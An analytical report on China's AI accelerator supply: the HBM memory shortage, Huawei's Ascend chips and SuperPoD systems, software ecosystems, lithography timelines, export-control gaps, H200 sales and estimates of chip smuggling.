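Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each holding 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks and the older 910B uses four. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025. These would have used 7.6 million stacks, allowing for the fifth of packages that fail. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch expects the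 stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT has made real progress but remains behind SK Hynix and Samsung. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was making small quantities of HBM3E, which accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide that spring. Two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). One of them said that in tests it performed more like HBM3, SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, when Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

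CXMT could mass-produce HBM3E memory in 2027, according to a Tom's Hardware headline, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

Huawei has also begun using memory it designed itself, starting with the Ascend 950. But it has disclosed little about production, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026), and Downing notes that nobody has publicly named the source of Huawei's HBM. Designing its own memory does not remove the shortage, because Huawei still needs a factory that can make and stack the DRAM.

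### Which part runs out first?

A company can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcer component allows:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator).

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators, which it worked out from the available memory.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
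|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips contain Chinese HBM. The figures for smuggled memory are especially weak, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products. The estimate of 240,000 may also be too high. Epoch had allowed for a slow start at CXMT, but Downing found no volume production there five weeks before the end of the year.

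Making the logic dies for all 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 5,200 wafers a month at 0.3 defects per cm², allowing for packaging losses, or about a quarter of even the low estimate of China's capacity. Memory is very probably the tighter limit for Huawei, unless SMIC's yields are much lower than that defect rate implies or Huawei gets only a small share of SMIC's wafers. Smaller designers with less political support may run short of wafers first, so Liang and Li could be right about many other companies.

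Market behaviour also suggests that memory is the bottleneck. CXMT is going ahead with a product even though most units fail, and Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

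The memory shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch expects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will make about a million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

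In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, so Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but four to six times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing power that China could use in early 2026. Chinese developers could therefore have enough domestic chips for very large training runs while remaining far behind in total compute. With that much memory, SMIC's wafer output could limit Huawei's chip production more than the memory supply does.

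### When will China have its own lithography machines?

A source told Reuters in July 2026 that China has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to a story that The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). The state-owned company Aishengna leads the work and reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

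The source said the Chinese machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts added that having a few machines does not show that a factory can use them for high-volume production, which requires accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers.

The EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in China built a prototype in late 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but many observers consider 2030 more realistic, according to Reuters reporting summarised by TrendForce. AI Futures Project collected other forecasts and made its own.

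| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, in 2024 | Catching up with ASML | 10 to 15 years behind |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV machines | 2032 to 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines | 2037 to 2044 |

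The forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they refer to different achievements. ASML had EUV machines that could count as pre-commercial as early as 2006, but TSMC did not begin 5 nm production with EUV until 2020. China could similarly make a few working chips in 2028 but need another decade to make millions.

AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history, using two methods. In the first, it judged the Chinese EUV prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC's 5 nm production came 14 years after the earlier date and 12 years after the later one, and adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. In the second, it counted 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's production. Adding 23 years to possible Chinese starting dates of 2015 and 2021 gives 2038 and 2044.

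A forecast based on one company's history can easily be wrong by several years. China already knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML employees, and can spend state money without waiting for customers. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work. But ASML relied on suppliers such as Zeiss, whose optics China has yet to match, and Chinese companies make under 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings even for older DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers have also preferred ASML's machines when they could get them, so domestic toolmakers have little production experience. Large-scale EUV production before the mid-2030s therefore seems unlikely.

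### Where the tool controls work and where they leak

The controls limit SMIC's expansion more than its current output, since the machines it already owns keep working. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. SMIC can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML, but Dutch controls still allow some other Chinese factories to buy the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. This leaves a gap, because a factory could buy machines to make older chips and later switch to advanced ones. The controls also miss some of Huawei's new factories, according to SemiAnalysis. China still provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

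A ban on servicing would also affect lithography machines that are already installed. They need spare parts and regular recalibration, and multiple patterning depends on very accurate alignment, so the most advanced production would probably suffer first. Chinese-made DUV machines would then be useful even if they were worse than ASML's, because foreign governments could not cut off their maintenance.

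Parts are harder to control than whole machines. The makers of the EUV prototype salvaged some parts from old equipment and bought others second-hand, using networks of intermediary companies to hide the buyer. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes components apart to learn how to copy them. Buying parts this way can keep a research project going, but it is unlikely to supply a factory that needs dozens of identical machines, each with over 100,000 components.

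Differences between countries' rules create further gaps. Epoch AI lists tools from the American company Lam Research for etching the vertical holes in stacked chips as controlled, but lists those from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. Most machines that bond chips together are also uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

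Huawei plans to use such machines to stack logic dies vertically, which would put more transistors in the same area without finer printing. Stacking worsens the yield problem because both dies have to work. At the defect density Epoch assumes for the phone chip, about half of two-die stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of those made from 800 mm² dies would, before counting bonding failures. Huawei is starting with phone processors and does not plan to stack logic in an Ascend accelerator until 2030.

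## Can Huawei's accelerators replace Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend accelerators already do much of the computing needed to serve AI users in China, but Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips. An Ascend is much slower than the Nvidia chip released the same year. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of Ascends into one machine. This approach suits some tasks better than others, and it depends on software that is years behind Nvidia's.

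### Chip against chip

The table gives speeds in petaflops, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, so speeds are comparable only within a column.

| Chip | Available | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 (at 16 bits) | – | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
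| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | – |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 4 | 288 | About 8 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | About 17 | 35 | 288 | 22 | – |

Most of the Huawei figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen (Xu, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the same memory bandwidths as the speech for the two Ascend 950 chips. Huawei's roadmap doesn't give the chips' power draw. At Huawei's Horinger site, 170 megawatts for about 113,000 chips is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the rest of the site.

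At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT, and Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. The B300 has only twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

Chips serve a user in two stages, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of the second. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters from memory for each token. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored at 4 bits each, the chip must read 25 GB. That takes about 16 milliseconds at the 950PR's bandwidth, 6 at the 950DT's and 1 at Rubin's, although chips spread this time across many users by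 answering them at once. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and saved its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles decode and training.

### The September 2026 roadmap

At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei said the 960DT, the training version of the 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that the 960PR will follow in the third quarter, one quarter early, and that the 970 is planned for 2028 and the 980 for 2029. Each generation is meant to double the speed of the last.

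"Ready" probably does not mean available in large numbers. In a question-and-answer session published in *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), Xu said large-scale supply of the older 950DT would begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The large machines built from 960s go on sale in the third and fourth quarters of 2027, according to *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026).

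The earlier date may also add little to China's total computing power. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice the memory, so both chips provide the same speed per unit of memory. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, switching to the 960DT would mean making fewer but faster chips.

Even if Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will stay well behind Nvidia. The 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which came out in late 2024.

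### How a SuperPoD works

Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging partial results and sit idle while they wait for data. In a conventional cluster, fast links join the eight chips inside each server, and a slower network joins the servers. Huawei says that when such a cluster has 100,000 chips, communication takes more than 40 per cent of the training time.

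A SuperPoD extends the fast links to a much larger group of chips. Huawei's first, launched in March 2025, connected 384 of its 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's systems of this kind are smaller, with 72 chips in one rack.

Nvidia can use copper cables within its rack. Copper can't carry that much data over long distances, and Xu said it could connect two cabinets at most. Huawei therefore links its cabinets with optical fibre, which needs a module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back.

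The SuperPoD's chips also share one system of memory addresses, so a chip can fetch data from another chip's memory much as it would from its own, without a conventional processor copying and repackaging the data. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, because the parts of the model that a token needs may be on different chips. Huawei designed its protocol for these exchanges, UnifiedBus, to replace several separate ones. Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's systems still use different links and networks over different distances.

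In 2025, Xu said Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin rack.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full plan | Nvidia Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 |
| 8-bit petaflops | 8,000 | About 1,200 |
| Total bandwidth of the fast links (TB/s) | About 16,300 | 260 |
| Cabinets | 160 | 1 |

The comparison overstates Huawei's advantage because a customer can buy more than one Nvidia rack. Seven racks, with 504 chips in total, could do slightly more arithmetic than the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips. Huawei's advantage would be faster communication within groups of more than 72 chips. Each Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its 72-chip rack, but only 100 to chips in other racks.

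Huawei's links also vary in speed. The full SuperPoD has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but traffic to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published how much data can pass between the two halves of the machine at once, which would help outsiders judge the design.

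Huawei's claims about efficiency are also hard to check. At the September conference, Huawei said a 100,000-chip cluster would use 35 per cent of its chips' peak speed if built from SuperPoDs, compared with 20 per cent if built from eight-chip servers (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). That is 1.75 times as much, but 财经网 reports 2.75 times, from a Huawei simulation. Neither figure compares Huawei's system with Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

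The machines have also turned out smaller than planned. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design, according to 董. The 960 version announced in September has 4,096, although Xu had promised up to 15,488 a year earlier. Scaling down may be sensible, because smaller machines are easier to build and keep running.

### The cost in power and failures

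Optical modules use power and sometimes break. For the 960 SuperPoD, Huawei developed a larger optical unit that sits close to the chips. It says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary modules, save 550 kilowatts and double the time between failures. (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 better fits the stated capacity of the new units.) The claimed saving is about 134 watts per chip, so ordinary modules would have used at least that much.

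Huawei expects the machine to be available 99.8 per cent of the time, which allows about 18 hours of downtime a year. A 100,000-chip cluster would need about 25 of them. If they failed independently, all 25 would be running at once about 95 per cent of the time.

A training run needs more chips if they are weaker, so chip failures are more common. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 50,000 chips would lose one about every 53 minutes, while a run on 3,000 much faster chips would lose one about every 15 hours. Developers limit the damage by saving the model's state regularly and keeping spare chips ready, but this takes time and money.

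Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950s. Its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, said clusters of this size were meant for training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and that six or seven Chinese developers would try to train such models over the next two years. The cluster's rated arithmetic speed equals that of about 130,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That would still be enough for a very large training run if the system works as intended.

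### CUDA and CANN

Most AI researchers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch. For each operation, the framework calls a small program called a kernel, written for the particular chip. If a kernel is missing, the model won't run, and if it is badly written, the chip is idle much of the time.

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, comes with large libraries of them. Nvidia has improved it over many years by working with the companies that use its chips most intensively. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

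Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. Comparing only chip specifications therefore probably understates Huawei's disadvantage.

Huawei is trying to make the Ascend easier to program. Earlier Ascends applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers, while CUDA programs divide the work into many small threads. The 950 can do both, which makes it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia, although the extra circuits take up space on the chip. Huawei also promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025. It now says outsiders make up 61 per cent of CANN's developers, and AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts monthly active developers at 5,270.

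HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, argues that CUDA matters less than it did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). HiSilicon has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. DeepSeek has released software tools that make Ascends easier for other developers to use, and newer programming languages such as TileLang let developers describe a calculation once and have a compiler adapt it to different chips.

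China's chipmakers also each use different software, which divides developers among them. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli of the chip designer Moore Threads complained that adapting to each vendor's tools was too heavy a burden on developers. A developer who leaves CUDA for CANN may have to repeat much of the work to use another Chinese chip.

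### Why training is harder to move than serving

Serving a finished model is a fairly stable task. Engineers can spend weeks adapting one model to the Ascend and then run the same kernels trillions of times. Separate groups of chips answer separate users, so a failure interrupts only some requests.

Training needs additional kernels to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and researchers keep changing the model's design, which creates more work for software engineers. All the chips also have to stay synchronized for weeks, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Small arithmetic errors that would hardly affect an answer can build up over many adjustments and ruin the training run.

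DeepSeek ran into these problems in 2025, when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. That attempt used older chips and software, so it doesn't show how the 950DT will perform.

Moving a finished model is much easier. DeepSeek released V4 with versions for both Ascend and Nvidia chips, according to chinaaidispatch in *The Exit*, a newsletter on Chinese AI. The Ascend version does not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic chips to run the finished models.

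Chinese companies have trained some models on Ascends. Huawei said in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascends. These claims come from the companies themselves. They make it believable that the chips can complete a serious training run, but neither model was at the frontier, and GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models. Training one of those main models in Zhipu's new data centre, which it has filled with Chinese chips, would be a better test.

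Huawei now says that tests of training on the 950DT have gone well, and Xu expects "a lot of AI model training" to use it from 2027, which implies that little frontier training used it in 2026. A Chinese developer could provide much stronger evidence by publishing details of a leading model's training run on 950DTs, including how long the run took, how often it stopped and how much of the chips' peak speed it used.

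### Who sells the most in China?

The research firm TrendForce expects foreign companies' share of China's AI server market to fall sharply in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

| Source of chips | Share in 2025 | Forecast share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
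| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign companies | 34% | 21% |

The forecast doesn't separate Huawei from Cambricon, its largest Chinese rival. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-designed accelerators, and that Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others produce the rest. TrendForce's figures imply that Huawei could have at most 71 per cent of the market for Chinese-designed accelerators, even if Cambricon and its other rivals sold nothing. The two estimates may be compatible if Huawei's chips are faster than the average Chinese accelerator.

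Xu said in September that Ascend had "surpassed" Nvidia in China, though he admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. He did not say whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power. The claim is plausible for current official sales, since ServerNews reports that the small batches of H200s Nvidia had begun shipping to the region brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. But official sales exclude smuggled chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the large stock bought in earlier years. Huawei can therefore outsell Nvidia in China while Chinese developers still do most of their important training on Nvidia hardware.

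Even with a large share of the Chinese market, Huawei supplies only a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

### Did the export controls create Nvidia's rival?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a captive market. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with CANN because they could buy faster Nvidia chips with better software. Once the controls removed that choice, developers had to find and report the Ascend's faults, which helped Huawei improve it, and their purchases funded the next generation. *The Exit* says that American officials had hoped to keep China dependent on weaker Nvidia chips, and that Chinese companies instead learned to do without them.

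Part of this argument is clearly right. Epoch AI describes the same cycle, in which heavy use exposes problems and fixing them attracts more use. But it thinks the process is at an early stage and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Xu argues on political grounds that China will not accept a future where others decide whether it gets chips, and that even less advanced chips are worth having if their supply is assured.

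The October 2022 controls may have sped up China's chip effort, but it began well before them. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014. Huawei launched its first Ascend in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, and Yicai Global's *Huawei extends AI footprint with launch of world fastest training cluster* describes a system with thousands of 910s that Huawei unveiled that September.

Earlier American pressure may also have played a part. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Huawei began its research on UnifiedBus the same year. The timing supports the view that restrictions pushed Huawei towards independence, but it also means that lifting the 2022 controls would probably not have made the company give up. Beijing has since restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, so American policy is no longer the only reason Huawei has a captive market.

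The other reply to the critics is that supply, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. Xu said Huawei could not meet demand even within China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He said sales of the 950DT would depend more on how many chips Huawei could supply than on persuading developers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, but the 256,000-chip cluster and DeepSeek's planned 160,000-chip site would together need 416,000 if the cluster uses 950DTs and the two projects are separate.

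Export controls on accelerators probably gave Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory limited how many it could serve. For now the shortage matters more, because extra demand mainly raises prices until new factories open. The demand could help Huawei later, since high prices help pay for factories and experience with CANN will still be useful when memory is easier to get.

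Sales of H200s in China would help settle the dispute if both governments allowed them in large numbers. If Ascend orders and prices then fell sharply, and developers stopped working on CANN, the critics would have good evidence that Huawei depended on a protected market. If Huawei still sold every chip it made, supply would be the better explanation. Records of Ascend orders from before October 2022 and from the following year, when Chinese companies could still legally buy H800s, would also help. A jump in orders and outside work on CANN soon after the H800 ban would support the critics, while steady growth from 2019 would suggest that Huawei was growing regardless of the controls.

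## How many American chips still reach China?

American chips enter mainland China through legal sales and smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, smuggling probably brought in more computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the 220,000 that Nvidia supplied legally as H20s. Legal sales of the better H200 began in 2026, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it by November.

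### Buying before the next ban

Each rule gave Chinese companies a reason to stock up before the next one. The October 2022 controls took effect too quickly for much stockpiling, but Nvidia's A800 and H800 then stayed legal for about a year. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Of that, $4 billion was due for delivery in 2024, but the US government banned both chips before the year began.

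The H20 replaced them and sold in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold nearly 1.5 million H20s for almost $18 billion before the April 2025 ban, or about $12,000 each. Sales seem to have sped up as the ban approached. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips of all kinds to China in 2024. That leaves almost half a million H20s for the first three and a half months of 2025, a monthly rate about 60 per cent higher than in 2024. The comparison is rough, and some buyers may have wanted the chips to run DeepSeek's R1 rather than to stock up before a ban.

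The Trump administration reversed the ban in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Beijing later restricted imports, and H20 sales did not recover.

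### The H200: approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips go from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they arrive. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January 2026 licensing rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

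Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies by May, but in July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The main obstacle was Beijing. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000, but wanted the companies to use Chinese chips to serve users. Chinese developers would then have Nvidia chips for training, which Huawei's chips do least well, and Huawei would keep the market for serving users. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), also thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its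 own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That left those chips in Hong Kong, which lacks enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

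Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). At 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 420 megawatts. One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume.

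Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion seems too low for the stockpile of 600,000 chips that Reuters reported. It works out to $4,000 per chip, a third of the average price of the much weaker H20. At an assumed price of $25,000, which is more realistic, the revenue would cover 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or Reuters' sources may have been wrong. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia gave it to investors in its quarterly results.

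Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The table compares several quantities of H200s with ChinaTalk's estimate that China could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

| Quantity of H200s | Number | Compared with China's 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026, at an assumed $25,000 each | 96,000 | 3% |
| Upper end of Beijing's reported approvals | 200,000 | 7% |
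| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 21% |
| IFP's estimate of what the American rule could allow | 1,000,000 | 36% |

Even a million H200s would give China's companies combined less computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But far fewer can matter a great deal to a single developer. Ten thousand H200s would roughly equal all the Huawei accelerators DeepSeek said it had in July, and would be enough for the 35-day training run in the first section's example.

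### Weaker chips that need no licence

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million export-compliant RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reported that the orders had grown to about 6 million cards by November.

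A chip below the licensing threshold is worth at most 0.3 H100-equivalents. Six million of them could add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, almost two-thirds of China's existing total, but Nvidia can't make nearly that many. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the October orders, and Radar Digital later said buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027. If 60,000 arrive, they will add at most 18,000 H100-equivalents.

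### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found limited smuggling and warned that it might grow. Once there was enough reporting, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

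CNAS ran a simulation many times, each time drawing values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, from ranges based on known cases. This produced a range of possible totals. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It considers the listings data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate what they have.

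The central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the same total using evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

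On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, it estimated a total of 700,000 through 2025. Combining the two approaches gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

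| Source | Year covered | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The figures are close partly because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024 and Epoch based its model of the Chinese side of the trade on CNAS's method. Epoch's totals are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers carried newer chips, with Nvidia's Blackwell generation making up about half of the 2025 total.

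The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share that is detected. If investigators and journalists had found 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million. Epoch based its central assumption about this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because it had no closer comparison.

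Two other kinds of evidence suggest that the trade is large. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the three months after the H20 ban, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could differences in record-keeping. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, so if a server is made in Malaysia and sold through a third country, China can record it as an import from Malaysia even though Malaysia doesn't record it as an export to China.

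### What the prosecutions show about scale

The largest American case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to an outside company that passed most of them on to China. The original indictment traces $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

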